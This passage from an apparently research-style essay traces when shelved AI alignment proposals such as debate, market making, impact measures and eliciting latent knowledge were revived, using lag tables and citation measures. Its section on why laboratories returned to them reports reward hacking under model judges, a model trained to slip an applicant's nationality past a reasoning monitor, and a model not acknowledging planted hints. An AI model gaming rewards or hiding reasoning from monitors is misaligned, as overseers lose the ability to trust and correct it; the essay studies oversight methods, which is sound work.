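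Designers must also decide which baseline to compare the world with. A comparison with the starting state would penalise the robot for changes other people make. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) therefore compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, as some earlier researchers had done. The robot then receives no penalty for doing nothing and no repeated penalties for the same broken vase.

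*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) gives a plausible reason why these measures have rarely been used outside gridworlds. They require the system to observe the state of its environment, and an agent that sends emails or edits software can't see most of what it affects.

In one arXiv search for work since June 2024 connecting impact measures with language-model agents, the most relevant result was *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). It extends attainable utility preservation to accept any scoring function in place of the values that a reinforcement-learning agent would calculate. It also adjusts λ during operation, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. These changes remove two of the obstacles to using impact measures outside gridworlds, so a little work on impact measures continues, at least on the theoretical side.

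### AI safety via market making

Hubinger proposed market making in 2020 as an alternative to debate. According to the survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), market making trains two models, a market and an adversary. The market predicts what a person will answer after hearing all the arguments, and the adversary earns a reward for changing that prediction.

Suppose the question is whether a bridge design is safe, and the market gives an 80% chance that the person will say yes. The adversary points out a missing calculation, and the figure drops to 30%. It then shows that the calculation is in an appendix, and the figure rises to 85%. After a fixed number of rounds, the person reads everything and answers, and the market is trained on that answer. After training, the developers discard the adversary and use the market to answer their questions. If no further argument can move the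 market's prediction, its answer should already account for the strongest arguments.

Unlike a debater, the adversary can argue in either direction. The method shares debate's main weakness, because a misleading argument will move the market as effectively as a true one.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) listed market making and debate among several promising techniques, none of which had been "proven out empirically". Several groups have since tested debate on language models. An arXiv search for market making with language models found one clear successor, *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which proposes it as a framework for systems of several language models and cites Hubinger's post. Elasky and colleagues still list market making among the protocols for scalable oversight, but they tested debate.

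This contrast makes it less likely that language models alone brought debate back. Both proposals need models that can argue in ordinary language, and both have had them for equally long. Debate also had several years of human studies, a well-known baseline and researchers who kept working on it.

### The problem of counting only successes

A list of revived proposals can't show how often shelved proposals return, because it leaves out the ones that didn't. Three revivals would be a high rate if four proposals had been shelved, but not if forty had.

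Such a list also makes the wait look too short. If researchers had shelved ten proposals in 2018 and three had returned after three, five and seven years, the average wait for those three would be five years. By 2026 the other seven would have waited eight years, so the average for all ten would be at least 7.1 years and could rise much further.

Including the quiet cases helps, but the number of revivals still depends on how closely the new work must match the old. A generous reader could find a successor to all seven proposals above, including quantilizers. A reader who applies all three conditions for a revival might accept only relaxed adversarial training, and perhaps approval-directed agents if others build on MONA. Searching by resemblance can overcount revivals, but searching by name misses ideas that return under a new one, as quantilizers arguably have.

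Quantilizers, impact measures and market making are a biased sample of the proposals that did not come back, because people still cite them. A fairer method would trace every entry in a list written before anyone knew the outcomes, such as Hubinger's eleven proposals of 2020. Even that would miss any proposal already forgotten by 2020.

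## How long did each revival take?

Most of these proposals have several candidates for the starting event and the return event that fix a revival lag. Three pairs of events work for every case:

- The first-test clock runs from first publication to the first test on a capable language model, meaning a general-purpose model that can do its part of the proposal in ordinary language.
- The gap clock runs from the last work before a pause to the first work after it. Both should be the same kind of work: theory, human studies or experiments on models.
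- The programme clock runs from first publication to the start of a series of linked studies that is aimed at current AI systems and goes on for at least a year. Known use in training a frontier model would also stop it, but no entry below relies on that.

The table gives the event and date behind each figure. Waiting times are counted up to October 2026. Where only the years are certain, a lag can be off by almost a year either way. "At most" means earlier work may exist, and "loose match" means the later work resembles only part of the proposal.

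| Proposal and first publication | First-test clock | Gap clock | Programme clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, May 2018 | 5½ years: debates with Claude 2, autumn 2023 | 2 to 3 years in human studies: end of 2019 to 2022 | 4 years: New York University studies, from 2022 |
| Oracle and tool AI, 2012 | Still waiting after 14 years | No clear gap in theory; experiments still waiting since 2017 | 11 years: Bengio's work, from May 2023 |
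| Eliciting latent knowledge, December 2021 | 1 year: contrast-consistent search, December 2022 | No gap | 1 year: probing work, from December 2022 |
| Iterated amplification, 2018 | At most 4 years: supervision of single steps, 2022 (loose match) | At most 4 years in experiments: 2018 to 2022 (loose match) | At most 4 years: the same work, from 2022 (loose match) |
| Approval-directed agents, 2014 | 11 years: MONA, 2025 | At most 5 years: decoupled approval, 2020, to MONA | Still waiting after 12 years |
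| Relaxed adversarial training, 2019 | 5 years: latent adversarial training, 2024 | At most 3 years in theory: 2019 to 2022 | 5 years: several groups, from 2024 |
| Assistance games, 2014 | At most 12 years: training with simulated users, 2026 (loose match) | No gap | At most 12 years: the same work (loose match) |
| Quantilizers, 2015 | Still waiting after 11 years | No long gap in theory up to 2024 | Still waiting after 11 years |
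| Impact measures, by April 2019 | Still waiting after at least 7½ years | No clear gap in theory | Still waiting after at least 7½ years |
| Market making, 2020 | 5 years: a framework for several language models, 2025 | At most 5 years: the same events | Still waiting after 6 years |

On the programme clock, counting from *Thinking inside the box* (2012), oracle and tool AI took 11 years to return if the endpoint is Bengio's essay of May 2023, or 13 if it is the founding of LawZero in June 2025. These figures don't apply to the first-test clock, because nobody appears to have published a test of the Scientist AI predictor. The starting date is also debatable, since LessWrong credits Bostrom with suggesting the name "Oracle AI", and he had already argued for consulting such a system in an early mailing-list message. Counting from that message would lengthen every figure in the row.

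The one-year figure for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is sound, but it measures how quickly experiments followed theory, not the length of a revival, because ELK had no dormant period. A stricter definition of return would require the use of such methods in training. The nearest candidate is *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), which uses a lie detector to pick out suspicious responses while training data are being labelled. It appeared four and a half years after the first ELK report. It is only loosely connected to ELK, and it is research rather than known practice at a frontier company.

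Five of the ten proposals had some kind of test on a language model within about five and a half years. Without the two loose matches in the first-test column, that number falls to four, and five proposals still have no such test.

The time to first test is also a flawed measure, because the proposals couldn't be tested until capable language models existed. All the tests in the table took place between 2022 and 2026, regardless of the proposal's age. Approval-directed agents and market making were both first tested in 2025, but their lags are 11 years and five years because they were published at different times. This column therefore mostly reflects when each proposal was published, and a long lag is weak evidence that researchers were slow to see a proposal's value.

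### Debate, from no gap to eight years

Debate has the best-documented history of the ten, which makes it easy to see how much the choice of events matters.

| Starting event | Return event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Publication, May 2018 | Human-written arguments about hidden stories, 2022 | about 4 years |
| Publication, May 2018 | Debates with Claude 2, autumn 2023 | about 5½ years |
| Publication, May 2018 | Khan and colleagues' experiments, February 2024 | 5¾ years |
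| Publication, May 2018 | Research plan for a safety case, May 2025 | 7 years |
| Publication, May 2018 | Comparison with ordinary training on AI feedback, August 2026 | 8¼ years |
| OpenAI's human debates, end of 2019 | Human-written arguments about hidden stories, 2022 | 2 to 3 years |
| Theory posts, December 2020 | Doubly-efficient debate, November 2023 | about 3 years |
| Any | None, since Irving was still working on debate in July 2022 | no gap |

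The estimate of roughly five to six years holds when a revival is dated by its first test, and it doesn't depend much on which early experiment one picks. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (December 2023) appeared between the Claude 2 trials and the paper by Khan and colleagues. It is about the theory of large games and used debate as a test case. (The "oracle" in its title is an optimisation routine, unrelated to oracle AI.) Language models played both debaters and judge, and the judge could either send the debaters back with feedback or end the debate and vote.

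The lags are shorter when measured by the gaps in activity. Theoretical work stopped about a year after the human debates run by Barnes and colleagues. Posts citing the proposal by Irving and colleagues appeared on LessWrong in July and December 2020, and the next major theoretical result was the doubly-efficient protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Between 2018 and 2023, the three kinds of work were never all dormant at once for as long as the headline figure.

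If only training counts, debate's return dates from later. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* says that many people in AI safety have overlooked the training side of the 2018 proposal. By this standard, the Claude 2 trials qualify only in part, since the two sides never replied to each other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) lists self-play training in 2024 and reinforcement learning with a weaker judge in 2026. It credits another 2026 study with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with a standard form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the judging instead of people.

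*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) bears directly on the original purpose of debate, because its rewards come from a weaker judge whose weights stay fixed. In other work on self-play training, rewards come from known answers or the rules of a game. A reader who counts a revival only once debate training has a demonstrated safety benefit could put the lag at about eight years.

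The start of a research programme on debate is harder to date. New York University's studies began in 2022, and Elasky and colleagues built their 2026 experiments on code that Samuel Arnesen first wrote for the university's project. If a programme needs an explicit plan, a better date might be 2025, when *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* set out what debate could contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and what research is missing. For debate as a training method, a programme may only just be starting. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* is the first note in a planned series. It doesn't yet train anything by reinforcement learning, but uses best-of-N sampling as a low-compute way to test how a set of rules behaves under optimization pressure. Choosing from ten arguments was enough to raise accuracy by 20% to 40%.

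If the programme is dated from 2022, it began before the first test, because it started with people as the debaters.

### A measure that needs no chosen events

Researchers who study science as a whole have the same difficulty with "Sleeping Beauties", papers that go unnoticed for years and then become popular. Earlier definitions set a minimum length of sleep and a minimum number of citations afterwards, so the choice of minimums affected which papers qualified. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) replaced these minimums with a single number, the beauty coefficient B, calculated from a paper's yearly citations.

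Plot the citations against time and draw a straight line from the year of publication to the peak year. A paper that gained attention steadily would follow the line, while one that slept would stay below it. For each year up to the peak, take the distance below the line and divide it by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. Then add up the results. If c<sub>t</sub> is the number of citations in year t and the peak comes in year m, the height of the line is

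ℓ<sub>t</sub> = c<sub>0</sub> + (c<sub>m</sub> − c<sub>0</sub>) × t / m,

and B is the sum of (ℓ<sub>t</sub> − c<sub>t</sub>) / max(1, c<sub>t</sub>) from t = 0 to t = m.

Suppose a paper receives 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 10 and 30 citations in its first seven years. A straight line from the first year's count to the seventh year's rises by about 4.67 citations a year.

| Year | Citations | Height of line | Shortfall | Shortfall divided by citations |
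|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 6.67 | 5.67 | 5.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 11.33 | 10.33 | 10.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 16.00 | 14.00 | 7.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 20.67 | 16.67 | 4.17 |
| 5 | 10 | 25.33 | 15.33 | 1.53 |
| 6 | 30 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to a B of 28.7. More than half of this comes from the two years with a single citation, because the division gives the most weight to years with the fewest citations. A paper scores zero if its citations grow in a straight line or peak in the year it comes out, and it can score below zero if it gets most of its citations early. Citations after the peak don't affect B.

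Ke and colleagues also define an awakening year, the year when the citation curve is furthest from the line. Here it is year 4, two years before the peak.

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22,379,244 papers from the natural and social sciences with at least one citation. They found no natural boundary between Sleeping Beauties and ordinary papers, whereas earlier studies had concluded that Sleeping Beauties were rare. Most papers had low scores, and the rest ranged continuously up to 11,600. The highest-scoring paper was a 1906 paper on adsorption, with an awakening year of 2002. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis scored 3,978 and had the same awakening year. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper questioning whether quantum mechanics was complete scored 2,258. About 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers received at least three quarters of their citations from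 other disciplines.

The top 1% began at a B of 33.21, so the invented paper just misses it. With 35 citations in its last year, it would score 33.7 and qualify. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020), which adapts the measure to pairs of papers that others cite together, points out that although B avoids arbitrary thresholds, the user still has to choose a cutoff to decide which papers count as Sleeping Beauties.

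The papers at the top of this list lay dormant much longer than anything in alignment. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) mentions a 1947 calculation about graphene that lay dormant for 56 years. The oldest proposals in the table above are 14 years old.

*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) cites an earlier study which found that a paper's chance of becoming widely cited falls steeply the longer it goes with hardly any citations. The length of the wait matters less for papers that are cited a little more often. Theorists have kept citing quantilizers, so their 11 years without a test on a language model are probably less discouraging than 11 years without citations would be.

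### Why citation counts suit alignment badly

The beauty coefficient requires a complete citation count for every year up to the peak, which is rarely available for alignment proposals. Tool AI, relaxed adversarial training and market making all began as online posts, and much of the later discussion was in other posts, which citation databases cover poorly.

The number of citations found for a paper can depend heavily on the database searched. In 1980 Eugene Garfield, who founded the first large citation index, introduced the term "delayed recognition" in an article in his own magazine. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, found 45 citations to the article in Scopus, 93 in Web of Science and 205 in Google Scholar, or 214 in total after removing duplicates and errors. They collected another 20 by hand from Garfield's own later articles because the databases had missed or misattributed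 them.

Garfield's article may be a case of delayed recognition, depending on whether those 20 self-citations count. With them, it had 21 citations by the end of 1990, too many to meet Garfield's own test. Without them, it had only 10 in its first 25 years, then 20 in the four years from 2007. It qualifies under the most widely used definition of a Sleeping Beauty. An alignment proposal that its inventor kept discussing in forum posts would raise the same question.

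B is also sensitive to small errors when citation counts are low. If the invented paper had received two citations in year 2 and the database had missed one, correcting the count would lower its score from 28.7 to 23.0.

OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, gives yearly citation counts for only the last ten years. For a 2012 paper, this leaves out the year of publication, where the line has to start. The debate paper is recent enough to avoid this problem, but since 2023 many researchers have had language models debate to improve translations or factual accuracy, with no interest in oversight. Citation counts don't separate this work from research on oversight, so they can't show which use of the idea revived interest in the paper.

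Growth of the field can also look like an awakening. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that AI safety research was growing fast, with an especially big jump in 2023. If a field doubled in size every year and a paper always got the same share of its citations, the paper's yearly counts might be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Its B would be 14.7, even though interest in it relative to the rest of the field never changed. Dividing each year's citations by the size of the field would remove the effect, but the result would depend on what counts as AI safety research.

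Ke and colleagues warn against comparing papers of different ages, since a recent paper has had less time to lie dormant. Recent papers may also not have reached their citation peak. If the invented paper received 60 citations in the following year, its B would jump to 51.1, even though its citations during the quiet years would be the same. Most of the alignment proposals that returned did so within the last four years, and their citations may well still be rising.

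Counting the lags directly avoids the problems with citations but leaves only ten cases, which are not a random sample of old proposals. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval for the share of proposals first tested within five and a half years would run from about 19% to 81%, based on five of the ten. The cases also aren't independent. Christiano helped to originate five of them (debate, iterated amplification, approval-directed agents, relaxed adversarial training and ELK), so his reputation and choice of subjects may have affected half the table.

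## What made the revivals possible?

Researchers may have returned to some old proposals because language models gave them something to test, but this doesn't explain every revival. Although every test on a capable model came in 2022 or later, people at New York University were debating about stories hidden from the judges before models could debate, theorists didn't need models, and Bengio proposed Scientist AI before anyone had built its components. The table lists what each line of work already had and which part arrived last.

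| Work | Already available | Arrived last |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments by people about hidden stories, 2022 | The 2018 proposal and lessons from OpenAI's human debates | A suitable dataset |
| Debates between language models, 2023 to 2024 | The dataset, a baseline and results with people | Models that could argue about a long story |
| Debate training by small groups, 2026 | Capable open models, and models to act as judges | Training at a price they could pay |
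| Theory of debate, from 2023 | Older mathematics of proofs and provers | A clear statement of the obfuscated-arguments problem |
| Probing for latent knowledge, 2022 | Linear probes and open models | The problem itself, as ARC stated it |
| Scientist AI, from 2023 | The oracle idea | Bengio's alarm at ChatGPT, then money; a working predictor is still missing |

### Models that can argue and judge

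In 2019, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* described debates in natural language as "well beyond the capabilities of present AI systems". One obstacle was length. The stories in the New York University debates averaged about 6,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), while GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, could take in only about 2,000 at a time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a version of GPT-4 that could take in 32,000.

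GPT-4 could read the stories, but when Michael and colleagues used it in place of the human debaters, they found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggested that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing and deceiving, or that they had not worked hard enough on its prompts.

Three months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported clear gains with GPT-4-Turbo in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had tuned the prompts, and the model wrote 16 versions of each argument, from which a second model picked the most persuasive. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much the newer model contributed. Models probably already had some of the capability that had seemed missing, and researchers had to learn how to draw it out. Even with these changes, the debaters were only just adequate. When human judges chose wrongly, the most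 common cause was a weak case for the right answer, usually because the debater had picked poor quotations.

The threshold also depends on the questions. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman reported that GPT-4 with web search scored 39% on the GPQA science questions, and he thought the models of late 2023 were not good enough to debate those questions.

Debate training depends on models as judges at least as much as on models as debaters. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements, which is a lot for a study of this kind. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used eight model verdicts per debate, and at that rate 6,476 human judgements would have covered only about 800 debates.

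### Access to a model's internals

Debate requires only text from a model, so Khan and colleagues could use commercial models through research access programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic without seeing any weights.

Probing a model requires access to its activations. A company's staff can read these in any model they run, but outsiders need models with published weights. Burns and colleagues used six models for contrast-consistent search, all with published weights. One of them, GPT-J, came from EleutherAI, which later built on the method.

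Open weights were therefore necessary for that work, but they don't explain its timing. All six models were public before ARC's report of December 2021, and linear probes dated from 2016, so somebody could have searched activations for truth without using labels a year earlier. ARC's report gave researchers a reason to try, though Burns and colleagues might have found one elsewhere.

### Questions with known answers

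*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also listed what a good test of debate requires. The experimenters must know the right answer, and a wrong one must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, who must still be able to check some facts. A full proof must be too long to fit in the debate, and there must be enough questions for statistical analysis. OpenAI's human debates drew largely on one book of physics puzzles, which was enough to find the obfuscated-arguments problem but not to measure small differences in accuracy.

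QuALITY, the dataset of questions about long stories, met most of these conditions when it appeared in December 2021. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) were already using a draft of it for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 freelance writers and released 2,944 arguments, half of them for wrong answers, hoping that such data would eventually be used to train models to write arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) then added a round of counter-arguments. The dataset was the last thing this part of the revival needed to begin, and models were brought in later.

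Good datasets have since become harder to find, because existing ones become too easy as models improve. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks in 2026 and found that most were either too easy for current models or full of unreliable labels. The small team that trained Qwen3 debaters used mathematics problems that the model had nearly mastered before training. The Google DeepMind researchers think this is why that team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made it worse at the task. The DeepMind researchers used a private set of harder problems, an option that few university groups have.

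### Affordable reinforcement learning

Self-play training was already available in 2018, when Irving and colleagues cited its success in Go, chess and the video game Dota 2. The large laboratories knew how to do it years before they had debaters that could use language.

Price mattered more to everyone else. At about $250 a run, comparing four sets of rules with three repeats each would cost about $3,000. A small group can afford that, and may get help paying for it. Elasky and colleagues had support from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, and credits from Thinking Machines, a company that rents out model training.

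Google DeepMind published no debate training of this kind before August 2026. Cost can't explain that, but the difficulty of balancing the game may be part of the reason. In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by swaying the judge with very long critiques. Training became stable only after the researchers limited critiques to 150 words or fewer, and they concede that the limit can stop a critic from properly explaining a real flaw. Nobody outside the company knows how many earlier attempts it abandoned.

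### People, money and institutions

Some researchers kept working on debate when they changed jobs. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and later to the UK AI Security Institute, which gave theorists an employer with no product to sell. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving's co-author on the theory, is also an author of Google DeepMind's training experiments. Bowman co-authored both 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues, the 2023 study of human debates and the experiments by Khan and colleagues. He continued even though the 2022 studies found no benefit from debate. Akbir Khan, then at University College London, thanked Beth Barnes and two others for "many formative discussions over the years".

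Having a supporter inside a laboratory does not guarantee a revival. Evan Hubinger, who advocated market making, joined Anthropic in 2023, but no comparable body of published work on it followed. Research on debate may have taken up some of the idea. Michael and colleagues pointed out that debate would be quite similar to market making if the judge model learned to predict its own final verdict and debaters were rewarded for shifting that prediction.

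The early debate studies were cheap and had many funders. Parrish and colleagues had support from Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Samsung, Apple and the US National Science Foundation, none of them dedicated AI safety funders. The human debates of 2023 took nearly a year, but most of the 19 participants were students, 12 of them from a university debate team. Khan and colleagues had a British research council grant, a university scholarship, and money from Anthropic and from organisations that support AI safety research, including FAR AI and the training programme MATS. The work could probably have continued if any one of these funders had withdrawn.

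Scientist AI depends much more on concentrated funding. A university can test debate with a few students and a set of stories, but training a new kind of predictor from random weights requires building an institution first. According to Patriquin (2026), *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Bengio tried ChatGPT in early 2023 and was alarmed by how fast AI was improving. He began work on what became LawZero in spring 2024. By July 2026 it had about 40 staff, hoped to reach 100 within a year, and had funding from backers including the Gates Foundation. It was also asking the Canadian government for money, partly to pay for computing. LawZero announced a donation of computing from NVIDIA the same month.

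### Why laboratories looked again

The basic reason researchers wanted the old methods is that people can't reliably reward what they can't judge, as Irving and colleagues argued in 2018. The problem was then a prediction about future systems, but it now arises in the ordinary training of current ones.

Human feedback is one source of trouble. According to Elasky and colleagues, models now rival the best people on tasks that a program can check, but lag in areas such as creative writing and experimental design. In those areas, developers rely on ratings by people or other models. Human ratings are expensive, and developers usually collect them in advance, so they apply to the outputs of an earlier version of the model. Model ratings are cheaper but easier to exploit. EleutherAI gives a related reason for its work on latent knowledge. It cites research in which training on human feedback made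 models less honest unless developers took steps to prevent it.

Reward hacking makes ratings by models riskier as training continues. A company might naturally use its previous model to judge the next one, so a weaker model would be judging a stronger one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reproduces this arrangement, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judging a stronger Gemini model on mathematics problems. Without a critic, the stronger model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic was added, and accuracy held near its peak.

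Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate (74.7%) than without it (72.6%), while training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Staying near the peak matters more in practice, because developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall on a task with no answer key, so they don't know when to stop training.

Written reasoning has also proved a less reliable guide than many researchers hoped. Many models now reason in writing before they answer, which seemed to offer an easy way to check on them. But in the 2025 loan experiment with MONA, ordinary training taught a model to pass along an applicant's nationality without the monitor noticing. In the same year, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reported that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints planted in questions, it acknowledged them only about a quarter of the time.

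These results strengthen the case for probing a model's activations or having a second model argue against its answer. They are weaker evidence of why the laboratories took up these methods. Google DeepMind says it studies debate because of reward hacking, and the judge in its experiments never sees the debaters' private reasoning.

LawZero also hopes for customers outside the laboratories. Patriquin reports that major insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI, which could make companies willing to pay for a guardrail. So far, demand for these methods has led to more research than use. Developers don't need debate when a program can check the answer, and no frontier company is known to use debate in production.

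### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, offered a more general explanation in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the networks were widely accepted only around 2012, after researchers had adapted video game graphics chips to run them. Hooker also warned that specialised hardware makes it increasingly expensive to pursue ideas that don't fit it.

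Debate between models was easier to revive because it takes text in, puts text out and ends in a single score, so researchers can run it with the tools that companies already use to train language models. Impact measures were harder to revive because they need a full view of the environment, which a language-model agent rarely has. Assistance games were also slow to grow, partly because of the computation they require.

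No computer can exactly calculate Scientist AI's ideal probabilities, so Bengio and colleagues plan to approximate them with a neural network. This adapts the idea to the dominant technology, but they would still have to pay for a separate training run on rewritten data, while their competitors build on existing models.

Quantilizers count against Hooker's explanation. They suit current hardware because they need only a language model and a second model to score its answers, yet no language-model test described as a quantilizer has turned up. Debate theory is another exception, because its progress depended on proofs. Even Lechner and colleagues, who argue that learning should be at the centre of research on scalable oversight, study learning mathematically.

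Hooker's argument also applies to the proposals that did return. If debate came back partly because it is easy to run on language models, its return is only weak evidence that it was the best of the old ideas.

### Necessary ingredients and helpful ones

Several ingredients weren't necessary, because at least one revival did without each of them. Theory and human studies of debate went ahead without capable models, as did debate between models without open weights. OpenAI found the central problem with debate using a book of puzzles instead of a large dataset. Probing needed neither reinforcement learning nor a large budget. A proposal doesn't always need one of its original advocates either, since Bengio took up the idea of restricting AI to answering questions without having worked on the oracle designs of 2012.

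Particular kinds of work still have requirements: experiments on models need a model that can do its part, and probing by outsiders needs open weights. Cheap training, ready-made datasets and people who changed employers probably made work start sooner or last longer. Demand is harder to classify, because the underlying worry already existed in 2018, but visible failures in training gave companies a reason to spend money on it.

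Capable models were clearly not enough to revive a proposal, since quantilizers and market making were not revived even though such models were available for them too. It is less clear why. They may have lacked a group committed to working on them, or researchers may have considered them and reasonably preferred something else.

There are too few cases to separate these explanations. Even if each of the six factors (models, open weights, datasets, cheap training, people and money) were either present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the three main cases cover at most three. Several factors also arrived together. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 showed what models could do, alarmed Bengio, and drew money and researchers into the field within months. The history of the revivals is not enough to tell what would have happened if the models had improved but the money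 had not followed.

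## Were the ideas revived on purpose or found again independently?

The researchers who revived debate knew the 2018 proposal and meant to continue it. Bengio probably arrived at something like tool AI independently, and the probing work on latent knowledge falls somewhere between deliberate revival and independent rediscovery. Researchers who know an old proposal can start from its known failures, which others may repeat. But when someone reaches the same idea independently, that supports the idea in a way its inventor can't.

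### Evidence of descent

Four kinds of evidence help to tell inheritance from independent discovery:

- Shared authors are the strongest evidence, since nobody can independently discover their own proposal. An old author may still have joined a project after the newcomers had the idea.
- A citation in the first new paper shows that its authors knew the older work by the time they published.
- Authors can say where they got an idea, but people forget what they have read and sometimes remember a borrowed idea as their own.
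- Shared vocabulary counts for more when the word is unusual. Anyone might call an argument between two models a "debate". Two groups would hardly both choose "consultancy" for a lone adviser who has to defend an assigned answer.

A citation alone is weak evidence that a paper took its idea from older work, because authors often search the literature after they have had their idea, and reviewers ask them to add what they missed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90% of authors who build on an older paper cite it, and that 60% of those who had the idea independently also find and cite it before publishing. If both explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, a citation raises the probability of inheritance only from 50% to 60%, while a missing citation lowers it to 20%. A missing citation is more informative whenever both groups usually cite the older paper.

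New work that repeats a peculiarity of the old is better evidence of a deliberate revival. Most debate experiments, for example, assign one side a wrong answer, as Irving and colleagues did in 2018, although their method doesn't require it. This is not conclusive, because anyone who starts from questions with two possible answers might do the same.

### Merton's multiples

Independent discovery is common in science. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples", and by 1961 he and Elinor Barber had examined 264 of them. He argued that multiples are the normal pattern, and that many discoveries seem to have a single author only because others drop their work when they see the result in print. On this view, once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people care about a problem,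 somebody will solve it, and probably more than one person will.

Independent discoveries of the same idea can be decades apart. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866 to little notice, and in 1900 Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns each reported similar results. Both cited Mendel, and both said they had reached their conclusions before reading him. Historians still disagree about whether to believe de Vries. His citation doesn't show whether his claim was true, since he would have cited Mendel either way.

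Merton's account suggests that the simplest alignment proposals should be the easiest to rediscover. The idea of letting a powerful machine answer questions but not act requires almost no technical background. A protocol with two opposed debaters, a judge and zero-sum rewards has more parts, so a later proposal that closely matches it is less likely to have been found independently.

### Debate

Debate passes all four tests. Irving kept working on it at three employers and co-wrote both the original proposal and the later theory. In 2021 he also wrote a paper on the alignment of language agents with Zachary Kenton, who was later first author of the 2024 paper that tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic.

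Bowman had no part in the 2018 paper, so the evidence in his case is what he said about his sources. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he named the proposal's three authors and related work by Amanda Askell, Barnes and Hubinger, and said his group owed "a big debt" to all of it. He also credited Tamera Lanham at Anthropic with helping to write up the agenda.

Bowman also described how his version differed from the original. He let the judge join the conversation. He also wanted judges to accept an answer only if they fully understood the case for it, whereas Irving and colleagues had aimed at arguments too large for anyone to write out. Such differences are hard to list without having studied the original, so this is stronger evidence of deliberate revival than a citation alone.

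### Latent knowledge

The link between ARC's 2021 report and contrast-consistent search is looser. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Burns and colleagues, mentions ELK only in its discussion of related work. There they list amplification and debate as attempts to supervise what people can't judge, and describe ELK as a reframing of the same issue. They call their own problem similar because it also concerns knowledge that people can't evaluate, but they say ARC treated it as a worst-case problem in theory, while they treated it as an empirical problem on which current models allow progress.

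Burns also made this comparison when he presented the work to alignment researchers, so it was not a late addition. He was content to use ARC's definition of honesty, too. The paper's acknowledgements list discussions with Barnes and Christiano about the work's longer-term impacts, so Christiano, who co-wrote the ELK report, had talked with the team before the paper came out. But the acknowledgements don't show where the method came from.

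Burns had his own reason for the method. He expected human feedback to stop giving a useful signal once models knew more than the people rating them, so he wanted a technique that used none. Success on today's questions might then be better evidence of how the technique would do on questions that nobody can answer. ARC's main approach, by contrast, had been to train a reporter on questions that people could answer and look for ways to keep it honest on the rest.

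Burns and colleagues' use of "latent knowledge" in their title suggests only a modest influence from ELK, because "latent" is a common word in machine learning for anything hidden inside a model. They knew of ELK and were glad to connect their work to it, but they seem to have reached their technique by a separate argument. Later researchers treated the two as one line of work. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* cites the 2021 ELK report, the paper on contrast-consistent search and Alain and Bengio's 2016 work on linear probes.

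### Scientist AI

In his May 7, 2023 essay *AI Scientists*, Bengio proposed systems that would build theories and answer questions but never act in the world on their own. He contrasted these "scientists" with "executives", which do act, and suggested banning powerful executives unless someone could prove them safe. He did not mention oracle AI or tool AI. The essay's four references all cover research on neural networks for inference and causal structure, and Bengio co-authored two of them. He presented the proposal as an extension of research he had pursued for years.

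The day after Bengio's essay appeared, one reader reposted it, called its structure very similar to the old tool AI proposals, and recommended Branwen's 2016 essay as the best reply. Another said Bengio seemed to hold the position Holden Karnofsky had held ten years earlier.

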